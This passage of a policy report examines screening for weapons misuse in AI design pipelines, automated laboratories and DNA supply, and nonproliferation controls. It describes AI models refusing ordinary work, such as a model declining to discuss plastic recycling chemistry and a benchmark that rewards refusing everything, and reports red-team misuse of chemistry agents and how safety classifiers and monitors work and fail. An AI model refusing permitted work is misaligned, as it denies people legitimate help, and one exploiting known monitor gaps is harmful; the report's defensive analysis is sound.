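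Government work follows a similar division. The UK AI Security Institute has published results on biology and chemistry. The Commission's counter-terrorism agenda covers homemade explosives through the precursor rules and leaves CBRN to a separate action plan, which will cover the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. The agenda describes CBRN terrorism as unlikely but high-impact. The US group set up in November 2024 to test AI for national security risks included conventional military capabilities in its remit, but it does not appear to have published results on explosives.

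The division makes sense because safety policies are meant for catastrophes, and a conventional bomb kills far fewer people than an engineered epidemic could. The 22 terrorist attacks completed in the EU in 2025, by any method, killed six people in total. Basic information about explosives was also widely available long before chatbots, so a threshold for it might apply to almost every capable model and do little to help a company identify which ones need extra protection.

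Terrorists, however, use explosives far more often than CBRN weapons. Europol reports that they have used AI applications for preliminary research into attacks, and the Commission's agenda says that people have misused generative AI to create instruction manuals. Ordinary refusals and account monitoring seem the right tools for this. Repeated questions about bomb-making are much the same warning sign that led police to the two men in Belgium, but a company can use that sign only if it looks for such questions and has a clear way to report them.

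That leaves advanced design work, where the likely user is a state or contractor seeking a better munition. A usage policy forbids this work, but tests for bomb-making advice or chemical weapons would not measure a model's ability to do it. To build a suitable test, developers would need the expertise and data of defence laboratories, which are also trying to make AI better at this work.

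## How can an AI system screen its own design requests and results?

A usage policy against weapons work has little effect unless the developer can tell when someone breaks it. The developer of an ordinary chatbot can check questions and answers. A discovery-to-production pipeline also produces candidate designs, synthesis plans and commands to machines, and its software can check each of these before it reaches a laboratory or supplier.

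An AI system needs to check its results as well as the requests it receives. The invented firm wanted floor tiles, so a check on its request would have found nothing wrong, but the material it arrived at was an excellent lining for a Morrow chamber.

### Where a check can sit

| Point in the pipeline | What the software compares | What a match usually does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The wording and the target property, with descriptions of prohibited work | Refuses the request |
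| The model's answer | The text, with the same descriptions and the conversation so far | Stops or withholds the answer |
| The ranked candidates | Each design's identity with lists, or its predicted properties with thresholds | Removes the candidate or refers it to an expert |
| The synthesis plan | The product, ingredients and steps, with lists and known hazards | Pauses until a person decides |
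| The call to a tool | The command and its settings, with safe limits and earlier commands | Blocks or changes the command, or asks permission |

Checking a request takes the fewest resources because the software has not done any work yet, but the request may reveal little about the user's purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters for language models, one for the user's request and one for the answer. The second filter checks the answer as the model produces it, so it can act before the answer is complete. In a newer version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the filter evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A furnace temperature, for example, is hard to assess without information about what the user wants to make.

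A design program may generate thousands of candidates and show the user the best ten, so it can screen the list before anyone sees it. MADDIE, a team of AI agents that designs drug molecules, is not yet connected to an automated laboratory. *MADDIE* (2026) recommends comparing each molecule's structure with those of known toxic and hazardous ones before making that connection, and involving medicinal chemists in the laboratory tests.

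The synthesis plan is a good point for human review because it shows what the robots will do before they start. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, describes Osprey, a system in which a person must approve each plan before the software can use any hardware. Each plan gives the reviewer a list of the resources it needs and a safety assessment.

The last check comes when the software calls a tool, for example to start a robot. Under the Safe-SDL framework, the software first runs the command in a simulated laboratory and sends it to the real equipment only if the simulated equipment stays within set limits. This mainly prevents accidents. A furnace can stay within its limits while making a controlled material, so a nonproliferation check would also need to identify what is in the furnace.

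Developers have to decide which matches justify a refusal and which a person should review. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that an agent's freedom to act should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of the action. By that principle, software could run a literature search without approval but would need it before sending a robot the recipe for an unfamiliar energetic material.

### ChemCrow and its successors

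ChemCrow is an early chemistry agent with built-in checks. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, including IBM's robotic chemistry platform, and used the resulting system to make an insect repellent and three catalysts.

When a user asks ChemCrow how to make a compound, the software looks up the compound's registry number and checks it against the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group's list of chemical weapons precursors. It stops if it finds a match. A second check looks up the compound's hazard label in a public database and gives the user a warning or an error if the label is "Explosive". The software also asks the user's permission before starting a synthesis on the robots.

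The first check is a control list in software form, so like the list, it can miss a newly designed molecule, which has no registry number or hazard label. Asking for permission protects mainly against the software's mistakes, because the person who gives permission is the one who wanted the compound.

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents discuss a research idea, use simulated instruments and write a paper. The system has four checks. The first labels each request "pass", "warning" or "reject", using "warning" for research that is risky but still worth doing. A monitoring agent then follows the discussion, a third check covers the use of instruments, and an ethics reviewer reads the paper.

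To test the system, Zhu and colleagues wrote 240 risky research tasks in six fields, including materials science, and another 120 tasks about using instruments safely. The system rejected 90% of 20 sampled biology tasks, while two earlier systems rejected 0% and 15%. But every task in the sample was risky, so the result does not show how often the system would reject harmless work. The scoring also gave each rejected task the highest safety mark, so a system that refused everything would have received a perfect safety score.

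The results for instruments are more informative. When the instructions were malicious, the monitor raised the share of safe commands from 5.8% to 47.5%. When they were harmless, the share rose only from 43.3% to 50%, so half of the commands still broke a safety rule.

Checking one command at a time can also miss a danger that builds up over several steps. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes SafeScientist so that it judges each command together with all the earlier ones and carries warnings forward between stages. The revised system uses five risk levels and can allow, modify or block a command and suggest a safer alternative.

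Swaminathan and colleagues found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist approved every command even though the sequence as a whole was unsafe. The new check caught 63 of them, including nine of the 11 in materials science. The check made each run 37 to 44% longer, but this would hardly matter in a laboratory like the one in Berkeley, where heating a sample takes most of a day.

The language model GPT-4o decided which sequences counted as unsafe. In an informal comparison, its safety scores correlated less closely with human ratings in materials science and physics (about 0.62) than in biology and chemistry (about 0.81), so the figures for materials science are among the least certain.

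Independent tests are harder on checks of this kind. Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, tried to misuse chemistry and materials agents and obtained a complete hazardous procedure in 25.6% of runs. A list of known hazards reduced this to 9.2%, and a check on the candidates or final output reduced it to 11.0%. All the hazards in the test were already known, so these checks failed fairly often even on the substances they were best placed to recognise. (Nobody tested whether the procedures would have worked.)

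### Matching names and predicting properties

A check that only matches names would miss Sample 214. A capability screening program could estimate the ceramic's wear and density from its composition and compare them with the performance entry on the control list. It would flag the version with a density of 3.9 before anyone made it. To flag the denser, unlisted version, the program would have to predict how well that version would work as a chamber lining.

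Yao and colleagues note that official registries give a firm basis for identifying known hazards, while predictive models cover more candidates but produce false positives and make errors on substances unlike those they were built for. New materials are, by definition, somewhat unlike existing ones. The software may also get a material's structure wrong, as GNoME probably often did, which makes any property calculated from that structure doubtful.

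Biologists have gone further in building and testing this kind of check. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences, which is a form of name matching. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) built a check that runs earlier in the process, on plans to edit human genomes. The software examines a structured plan instead of the user's own description, then allows the plan, flags it for review or refuses it. It also reports its evidence and keeps a log.

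Ali and colleagues separately tested a program that screens sequences by their likely function. It flagged 72% of the safe stand-ins they used for harmful sequences (95% confidence interval 43 to 89%), with a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. The program is not yet part of the released software.

The software itself refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If those plans count as 288 separate tests, the true refusal rate is probably no higher than about 1%. But the plans came from only three templates. If each template counts as one test, the rate could be as high as 63%. A materials developer who tests a screen on hundreds of variations of a few familiar alloys would have the same problem.

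Ali and colleagues found that general language models did not screen sequences reliably, although asking one whether a design looks dangerous would be simpler than building a specialised predictor. Bran and colleagues had a related problem in 2023, when GPT-4, used as a judge, rated fluent but wrong chemistry above the more accurate answers that human chemists chose. The 2023 result is old, but the sequence tests included models from 2026.

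A sensible system would probably use both name matching and property prediction. Name matching is fast, and a match with a control list has a clear legal meaning. Property prediction could then screen the designs that match nothing on the list, as long as an expert reviews any design it flags and the system doesn't refuse it automatically.

### The nuclear-content classifier

The best-documented check for nuclear work is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter sorts e-mail. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its announcement on 21 August 2025.

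According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing what the company's Claude models would reveal about nuclear weapons. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier.

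The agency could not reveal secrets and the company did not want to reveal its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

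Those three figures can all be true only if roughly three quarters of the prompts were worrying, which would leave about 80 harmless prompts in a test of 300. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations would have about 36,000 false alarms.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic and found some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

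Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a model depends on its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a strong objection to any claim that the classifier keeps secrets safe. It is weaker for dual-use engineering, where a model can help with problems that are not secret. A worrying conversation may also be worth investigating even if the model's answers were useless.

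The larger limitation for materials is that the classifier classifies conversations. It may detect that someone is discussing a weapon, but Anthropic's description does not suggest that it can determine from an unfamiliar alloy's composition whether the alloy would be useful in nuclear equipment.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a design service receives a million requests, ten of which are dangerous. Its check catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. These rates are better than the published results for most of the systems above. On average, the check will flag 9.9 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 500 will be for a dangerous request.

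At ten minutes each, the 5,010 alerts will take a reviewer 835 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The reviewer will see hundreds of harmless requests for every dangerous one and may start approving requests out of habit. *Safe-SDL* similarly warns that laboratory operators become less vigilant when they have too much information to monitor.

Better detection would hardly help. Raising it from 99% to 100% would add a tenth of a dangerous request on average, while halving the false-alarm rate would save the reviewers 2,500 alerts. Developers can also add a second check or move the check to a later stage, where there is less to screen:

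| Arrangement | Dangerous cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Harmless cases for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on a million requests | 9.9 of 10 | 5,000 | about 505 |
| A second check on those alerts (95% detection, 2% false alarms) | 9.4 of 10 | 100 | about 11 |
| One check on 10,000 synthesis plans | 9.9 of 10 | 50 | about 5 |

The second row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a request that causes an error in one program may well cause an error in another. The third row assumes that one request in 100 leads to a synthesis plan and that all ten dangerous requests do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar two-step arrangement, which saves computation by running the more demanding check only on content that a lighter one has flagged. It also notes that OpenAI's first step checks only whether the content concerns biology.

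Published accuracy figures can hide how much work goes to reviewers. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter for AI agents that use outside tools. The filter can allow a message, deny it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, it referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person. The false-positive rate for the same run was either 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how one counted the referrals. The study sensibly recommends that developers publish the referral rate too.

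False alarms also affect some users more than others. Requests for cake recipes will rarely trigger a nuclear or explosives check, so most of the 5,000 alerts would come from requests by reactor engineers, mining chemists and others in neighbouring fields. If those people sent 20,000 of the million requests and accounted for all the false alarms, the service would flag a quarter of their requests. Many would presumably switch to a service that did less checking.

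Early models differed greatly in how often they refused. In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) put 512 science questions, mostly about controlled drugs, to four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%, Grok-2 refused 20%, GPT-3.5 refused 10% and a model from Mistral refused none. Some of the questions deserved a refusal, so these are not false-alarm rates, and all four models are long out of date. But the paper reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not discuss chemical methods for recycling plastic, and that refusal is hard to justify.

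One remedy is to exempt people with a good reason to ask. In a 2025 safety plan, Anthropic combined filters that block answers immediately with more powerful ones that look for misuse afterwards, and it gave some users access to models without the blocking filters. A reactor laboratory could apply for such an exemption, though the developer would have to verify the laboratory's identity.

### Who should see the screening criteria?

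Control lists are public, so a developer can copy them into software without revealing anything. The criteria for capability screening are more sensitive because they have to describe what would make an unlisted material useful in a weapon. For example, an official who explained why the denser Sample 214 was worrying would also point a weapons programme towards denser ceramics.

A property predictor is even more sensitive. A program that can recognise a better chamber lining can also rank a thousand candidate materials for that use, so a weapons programme could use it as a design tool. Making the predictor better at screening would also make it more useful to such a programme.

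Developers have found partial ways to share screening tools without revealing the sensitive information behind them. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs but not the underlying secrets. Yao and colleagues published broad hazard classes but withheld the substances and the agents' answers. The hazard data released with BioFirewall contain scores, gene names and numerical representations of sequences, but not the sequences themselves. That works for a program that only measures how similar a new sequence is to known ones. It would be harder to separate a materials predictor from the knowledge that makes it dangerous.

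A national laboratory could instead keep the predictor and tell the developer only whether a design needs review. The developer would have to send its customers' unpublished designs to a government, which many companies, especially foreign ones, would refuse to do. Anthropic and the NNSA avoided this problem during testing by using artificial prompts, but a live service has to check real designs.

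Secret criteria are also harder to correct. Outside scientists cannot point out that a threshold is wrong, and a researcher whose design is held up may never learn why. An independent reviewer with the right security clearance could check a sample of decisions, including some the software allowed, to see whether the criteria work.

No general rule requires developers to run any of these checks. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that screening at the boundary between digital design and physical execution "remains largely voluntary". A company can leave the checks out of its pipeline, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

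## What can laboratories and suppliers check before anything is made?

A laboratory that receives a design can check it even if the developer of the design software did not, and some checks are possible only at the laboratory. Ali and colleagues built BioFirewall to screen plans for editing genomes, but it does not cover what a laboratory does with a plan after the software has approved it.

Before starting a job, a laboratory can check who the customer is, what the order contains and which instruments the work needs. It can also require a person's approval and keep a record of the decision. Many automated laboratories have safety systems that stop a robot or furnace in an emergency, but *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that equipment safety and misuse need separate controls.

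### What cloud laboratories check now

In a survey for RAND, an American research organisation, Lee, Persaud and colleagues (2025) described 15 cloud laboratory organisations around the world. Their report, *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors*, records each one's location, size, number of instruments and field of science. Brockmann and colleagues, who draw partly on this survey, write that the first cloud laboratories appeared in the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the number of commercial providers lower, at a handful with few customers. With either number, a government could contact every provider in its country within a week.

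Each provider decides for itself how to screen. According to Brockmann and colleagues, press and journal articles about possible misuse prompted at least some providers to start checking the experiments customers request. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of Emerald Cloud Lab, which authenticates its users and checks their commands against a set of authorised experiments. This is practical because cloud laboratories mostly offer a fixed menu of operations, so a provider can decide in advance which customers may use which instruments and block any command that is not on the menu. These checks should work better against software errors and intruders than against customers who misuse authorised experiments.

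Brockmann and colleagues question how far providers can verify what customers say about themselves when opening an account. They expect this check to hinder a small group more than a state.

The job may not give the provider much warning either. A listed chemical or pathogen is a clear reason to stop, but Brockmann and colleagues find few other warning signs that a company could use when the work involves developing new agents with particular properties. Sample 214, the invented ceramic, would be just as hard to spot, because the laboratory would see common ingredients, an unlisted product, a routine wear test and a customer who makes floor tiles.

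However, the laboratory would be the first to learn that the ceramic wears half as fast as velorite. It could then check the results before sending out the data or making a larger batch, but only if someone there knows what velorite is used for.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Order screening is most developed for synthetic DNA. Before a company makes a gene that a biologist has ordered, it compares the sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, software examined the order in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, and flagged a stretch if its best match was a regulated agent. It did not flag the stretch if an unregulated organism had an identical sequence, since dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones.

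The company also checks the customer. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so when the company finds a match, it asks who wants the DNA and why.

Nucleic acid screening was voluntary in the United States for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from government guidance in 2010, through the industry's own standards, to an executive order that made screening a condition of federal research funding. Another executive order overrode that requirement in 2025 and left the rules uncertain for more than a year.

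The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

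- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who violate it can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. A violation can also count against their institution.

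Benchtop machines needed their own rule because they make DNA in the customer's laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. Under the new policy, a machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The rule applies to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require them to.

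Sales to private buyers are the largest gap in screening. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend the screening requirement to all suppliers, but neither had become law by mid-November. Legislation for the whole market has broad support. Major American DNA companies have endorsed it, and IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* mentions a public letter to Congress whose signers include the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

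*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to follow them.

### How well DNA screening works

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study by Wittmann and colleagues, who used protein-design software to produce altered versions of proteins of concern. Existing screening tools, which match sequences, did not detect them reliably. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised screening methods improved detection substantially. DNA suppliers had the same difficulty that export officials have with unlisted materials, because the software had changed the sequences they were looking for but may have left the proteins' function intact.

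Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer a sufficient safeguard, because techniques for assembling DNA have improved. They expect many current screening procedures to need updates as AI agents become more capable. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on screening shorter sequences, securing benchtop machines and building better detection software. The review of AI and biosecurity also recommends that suppliers consider related orders together.

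By 2030, Sentinel Bio and IFP want more than 80% of DNA and benchtop suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio funds this work, so it has reason to be optimistic about it, but it also says it would give screening a lower priority if screening stopped being a robust safeguard.

### What carries over to materials

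A DNA order describes the product exactly, but an order for a material's ingredients usually does not, because the product depends on how the customer combines and heats them. Two samples with the same composition can have different structures and perform differently. A supplier therefore has no single sequence to check, and no reference collection of dangerous materials would cover one that nobody has made before.

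Someone who wants to make a new ceramic can buy oxide powders from many chemical companies, which sell the same powders for glass, paint and electronics. Under the EU's rules on explosives precursors, sellers of ordinary chemicals ask about a buyer's trade and intended use. This is practical because the list of restricted precursors is short and officials know what each one can do. Asking the same questions about every sale of oxide powder would yield very little information for the amount of paperwork involved.

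| | DNA order | Order for a material's ingredients | Job for an automated materials laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller sees | The full sequence | The name and amount of each ingredient ordered | Ingredients, steps and requested tests |
| What the seller can compare it with | Regulated pathogens and toxins | Lists of controlled substances | Control lists, including limits on performance |
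| Main difficulty | Altered sequences that keep their function | Many sellers and many harmless uses | Predicting what an unfamiliar product can do |

An automated laboratory is therefore a better place to screen materials than an ingredient supplier. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype, built at a hackathon, that reads a customer's complete experimental plan. Gault reasons that a reviewer who sees one chemical or one step at a time can miss a problem with the whole experiment. The software checks for safety and security concerns, as well as shipping, waste and equipment problems that a laboratory would want to know about anyway. The prototype is for biology and chemistry, and a materials version would still need a way to predict what the product could do.

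The rule for benchtop DNA machines is harder to apply to furnaces. Tomašev and colleagues suggest building security hardware into small DNA and chemical synthesisers so that they run only jobs carrying a digital signature from a certified source. A DNA machine has to receive the sequence, which is the information a screener needs, but a furnace receives only temperatures and times. Unless the furnace is part of a system that also weighs the ingredients, a signature would show only that somebody approved the heating programme, not what was in the crucible.

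### When a person should approve an experiment

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a separate AI system examine each request to a cloud laboratory. If it predicts a risk above a set limit, the laboratory would halt the job until a person has reviewed it. Their example is a biological sequence, but a materials laboratory could use the same check to flag energetic materials, products near a control-list threshold, or a sudden jump in quantity from grams to kilograms.

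A customer's own approval does little against misuse, as with ChemCrow, so the reviewer should work for the laboratory and be free to refuse a job. For biosecurity, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends that laboratories record which requests need review, when to pass them to a person and who is responsible for the decision. Without this record, a reviewer may assume that a colleague has already dealt with a doubtful job.

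The A-Lab ran about 21 recipes a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, checking them all would take three and a half hours a day for that one laboratory. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to increase the number of experiments, and warn that people tend to trust an automated system's judgement too readily. They suggest letting software settle minor cases.

A reviewer could also approve a range of experiments in advance, much as an officer licenses a whole project, and the software would have to stop before going outside that range. For the Berkeley battery project, that might have meant one careful decision at the start and a few later, instead of 352 quick ones. But the reviewer has to foresee which parts of the range might contain something sensitive, and nobody would have foreseen Sample 214.

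Ferreira da Silva and colleagues would let an agent do more without approval only as evidence of its reliability builds up. That makes sense for preventing accidents, because a hundred successful runs are some evidence that the next one will be safe. A good record is much weaker evidence that nobody will misuse the agent, because a customer can behave well for a year before requesting a harmful experiment.

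### What software may buy

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends limits on autonomous purchasing, which could be simple. A laboratory could let its software reorder chemicals from an approved list, up to a set amount, but require a named employee to approve any new substance, new supplier or unusually large quantity.

Laboratories and suppliers can apply quantity limits without understanding the design. At the A-Lab's pace and 5 grams a sample, an order for 30 kilograms of a single ingredient would roughly equal the laboratory's entire output for nine months. The order might be a typing error or an attempt to get a bulk discount, but a person should review it before the software pays.

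Such limits are most useful against software that exceeds its instructions and against one dishonest employee. They do little if the laboratory's managers want the material, since the managers set the limits. In that case, the outside supplier has to notice the odd order, but it may know nothing about what the laboratory usually makes.

### Records that laboratories could share

Automated laboratories already record most of what their machines do, and those records can later be used as evidence. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want the record of each run to include the plan, the commands, the versions of the software and data, and every human approval. They also propose signed records that nobody can alter. One laboratory could then rely on another's work without taking control of it, which would help if an experiment moved between sites.

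Records kept mainly to make science trustworthy could also help with nonproliferation. At present, a laboratory that turns away a suspicious customer has no general way to warn other laboratories. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report a proposal for a security consortium of cloud laboratories, modelled on the way DNA companies have regulated themselves. Members of such a group could tell one another when they refuse a customer, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do when they refuse an export.

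Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract and automated biology laboratories. It also wants to combine signs of misuse from different parts of the supply chain and develop ways to pass them to the police. The new American DNA policy goes further by requiring verified screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

A shared list of refusals would also spread mistakes. If one laboratory wrongly turned away a small company, the others might all refuse it without asking why. The company would need to know about its entry and have a way to challenge it, but a police investigation might make that difficult.

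### Cost, secrecy and laboratories that opt out

Customer checks are a greater financial burden on small sales than on large ones. A few hours of checks would add little to a cloud laboratory contract at $50,000 a month, but would cost a chemical company more than it earns from a small jar of powder. According to NTI, responsible firms in the DNA industry have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. NIST's duties under the new policy also depend on available funding, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom Wang also quotes, expects a large increase in work for the staff who oversee biosafety at research institutions.

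Customers' privacy is easier to protect when screening DNA orders than when screening materials. SecureDNA, a screening system, can compare an order with a database of hazards without revealing the customer's sequence or the contents of the database. A materials laboratory could probably check a composition against a confidential list in a similar way. But a ceramic that isn't on the list would not be flagged, and to predict its performance usefully, the laboratory would need to see more of the design than many customers want to share.

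Companies may become more secretive if AI does more of the inventing. Tomašev and colleagues point out that patent offices may refuse to protect a discovery that AI made without substantial human input. A company could instead keep the discovery as a trade secret, which would give it a strong reason to keep its recipes and failed experiments out of any shared record. Customer names and refusals would be easier to share than designs, and may be more useful when the material is unfamiliar.

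Some laboratories will not take part in screening. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) recommends letting suppliers adopt DNA screening in stages, so that one with little money can start with basic checks and add others later. This could bring in laboratories that are willing but short of staff. It would not affect a provider that advertises its discretion, or a state that owns its laboratory and never sends a design to anyone else. Outsiders can check only the equipment and ingredients that such a state still has to buy.

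## Who could change the rules, and could better detection make up for weaker controls?

A laboratory that prefers not to screen its customers will probably start only if a government makes it. Governments can tighten the rules on sensitive materials by several routes, which differ in how many countries have to agree:

| Route | Who must agree | How long it takes | What has happened on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
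| Existing control bodies | Every member | Often several years, including national law | The Australia Group discussed it in June 2026 |
| National controls among allies | Each government for itself | Hours for an American letter, much longer for a list entry | The US restricted two Anthropic models, then lifted the order |
| Resolution 1540 | Nine of 15 Security Council members, with no veto | Unpredictable | The 2004 text does not mention AI |
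| Published guidance | One government, or the European Commission | Probably months | SIPRI recommends it |

If all of these prove too slow, governments could put more effort into detecting weapons programmes instead.

### The control bodies and their members

When a control body agrees on a control-list entry, dozens of supplier countries then apply the same wording. The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, has at least discussed AI. At their meeting in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026, its members "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026). They also discussed new ways of producing chemicals and controls on intangible transfers. They updated their control lists, but the closing statement does not connect any of the updates with AI.

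The Australia Group may find it easier to act than the other main regimes, because Russia is not a member. Many nonmember countries also use its lists, and in 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally committed to its rules, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. But an entry on its lists would not help with a new reactor alloy, which is a matter for the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

In May, Tropepi told the treaty's review conference what the Nuclear Suppliers Group had done since 2022, and did not mention AI. The work included a five-year review of enrichment technology, which concluded in 2024 that the group's arrangements for enrichment exports needed no change. A five-year review suits centrifuges better than AI models, which change faster. The group also offers good-practice advice on intangible transfers, which a government can follow without waiting for a new entry on the control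 lists.

Allies can adopt national controls together without Russia's consent, as Britain and the United States did for 3D printing equipment in 2024. SIPRI's 2026 analysis suggests new entries, in the Wassenaar Arrangement or at EU level, for particular sensitive AI technologies such as facial recognition. These could include technical parameters that make models and training data easier to classify. Governments might write similar entries for software trained to propose materials that meet a listed threshold. SIPRI also suggests wider controls on military end uses in high-risk destinations. None of these measures would bind suppliers in other countries.

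### Resolution 1540 and published guidance

Resolution 1540 already binds those other countries. Amending it would be difficult while the Security Council's permanent members are so divided, but an amendment may not be necessary. The duty to control exports follows the existing lists, so a new entry on the suppliers' lists should widen every country's duty without another Council vote, though countries may differ in how well they enforce it.

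Guidance is probably the easiest step, because a government can explain its existing law without asking anyone else. SIPRI wants states to say when they think an algorithm, data set or model counts as "required" technology or "specially designed" software. Many states are unsure how to apply these terms to AI. SIPRI also wants states to be clearer about which end uses of AI should trigger controls.

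If the ceramic in Sample 214 had the lower density that put it on the list, guidance would help the imaginary firm that found it work out whether it needed a licence to send its model or training data abroad. Guidance would do nothing about the denser, unlisted version.

### The 2026 review conference and the G7

The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could have given political support to any of these reforms at their review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. A review conference cannot change a control list, but its final document can influence governments. The 2010 document encouraged states to use internationally agreed guidelines in their own export controls, and the suppliers still cite that passage.

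The 2026 review conference produced no final document. It was the third in a row to end without consensus, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the next is in 2031. The main dispute was over a paragraph on Iran's nuclear activities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a smaller decision on improving the review process itself. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still described divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

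Agreement on the final draft would have made little difference to AI-designed materials. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) compares successive drafts. The second revision called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times and for steps to reduce the risks from AI. The third replaced this with a general reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", which the final draft kept. Even the stronger wording was about the use of existing weapons, not AI that helps someone make new ones.

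This is typical of the treaty's debates on new technology. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore* finds that these debates have focused overwhelmingly on military applications, such as AI in nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons.

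The G7 countries have shown some interest in AI but so far have not announced any rules to fill the gap. In April 2026 the nonproliferation directors of the G7 (2026) issued a statement supporting IAEA inspections and the peaceful use of nuclear technology, but it mentioned neither AI nor export controls. A year earlier, the nuclear safety and security group of the G7 (2025) had welcomed presentations on AI by Canada's nuclear regulator, an Italian ministry and two research centres. Several G7 members are major nuclear suppliers and could coordinate their national controls.

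### Controls as a barrier to development

Many developing countries think the suppliers' controls already go too far. They point out that the treaty gives its members an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) emphasised this right at the review conference. In a second statement the same day, the movement insisted that efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons proceed together with disarmament. At a 2024 preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations record, the movement called limits on peaceful nuclear exports to developing countries inconsistent with the treaty.

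The disagreement affects even the wording of diplomatic texts. In a June statement, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the European Union regretted that the conference had not produced clear language on the essential role of export controls "without mentioning undue restraints". The EU thinks the controls help suppliers and recipients work together.

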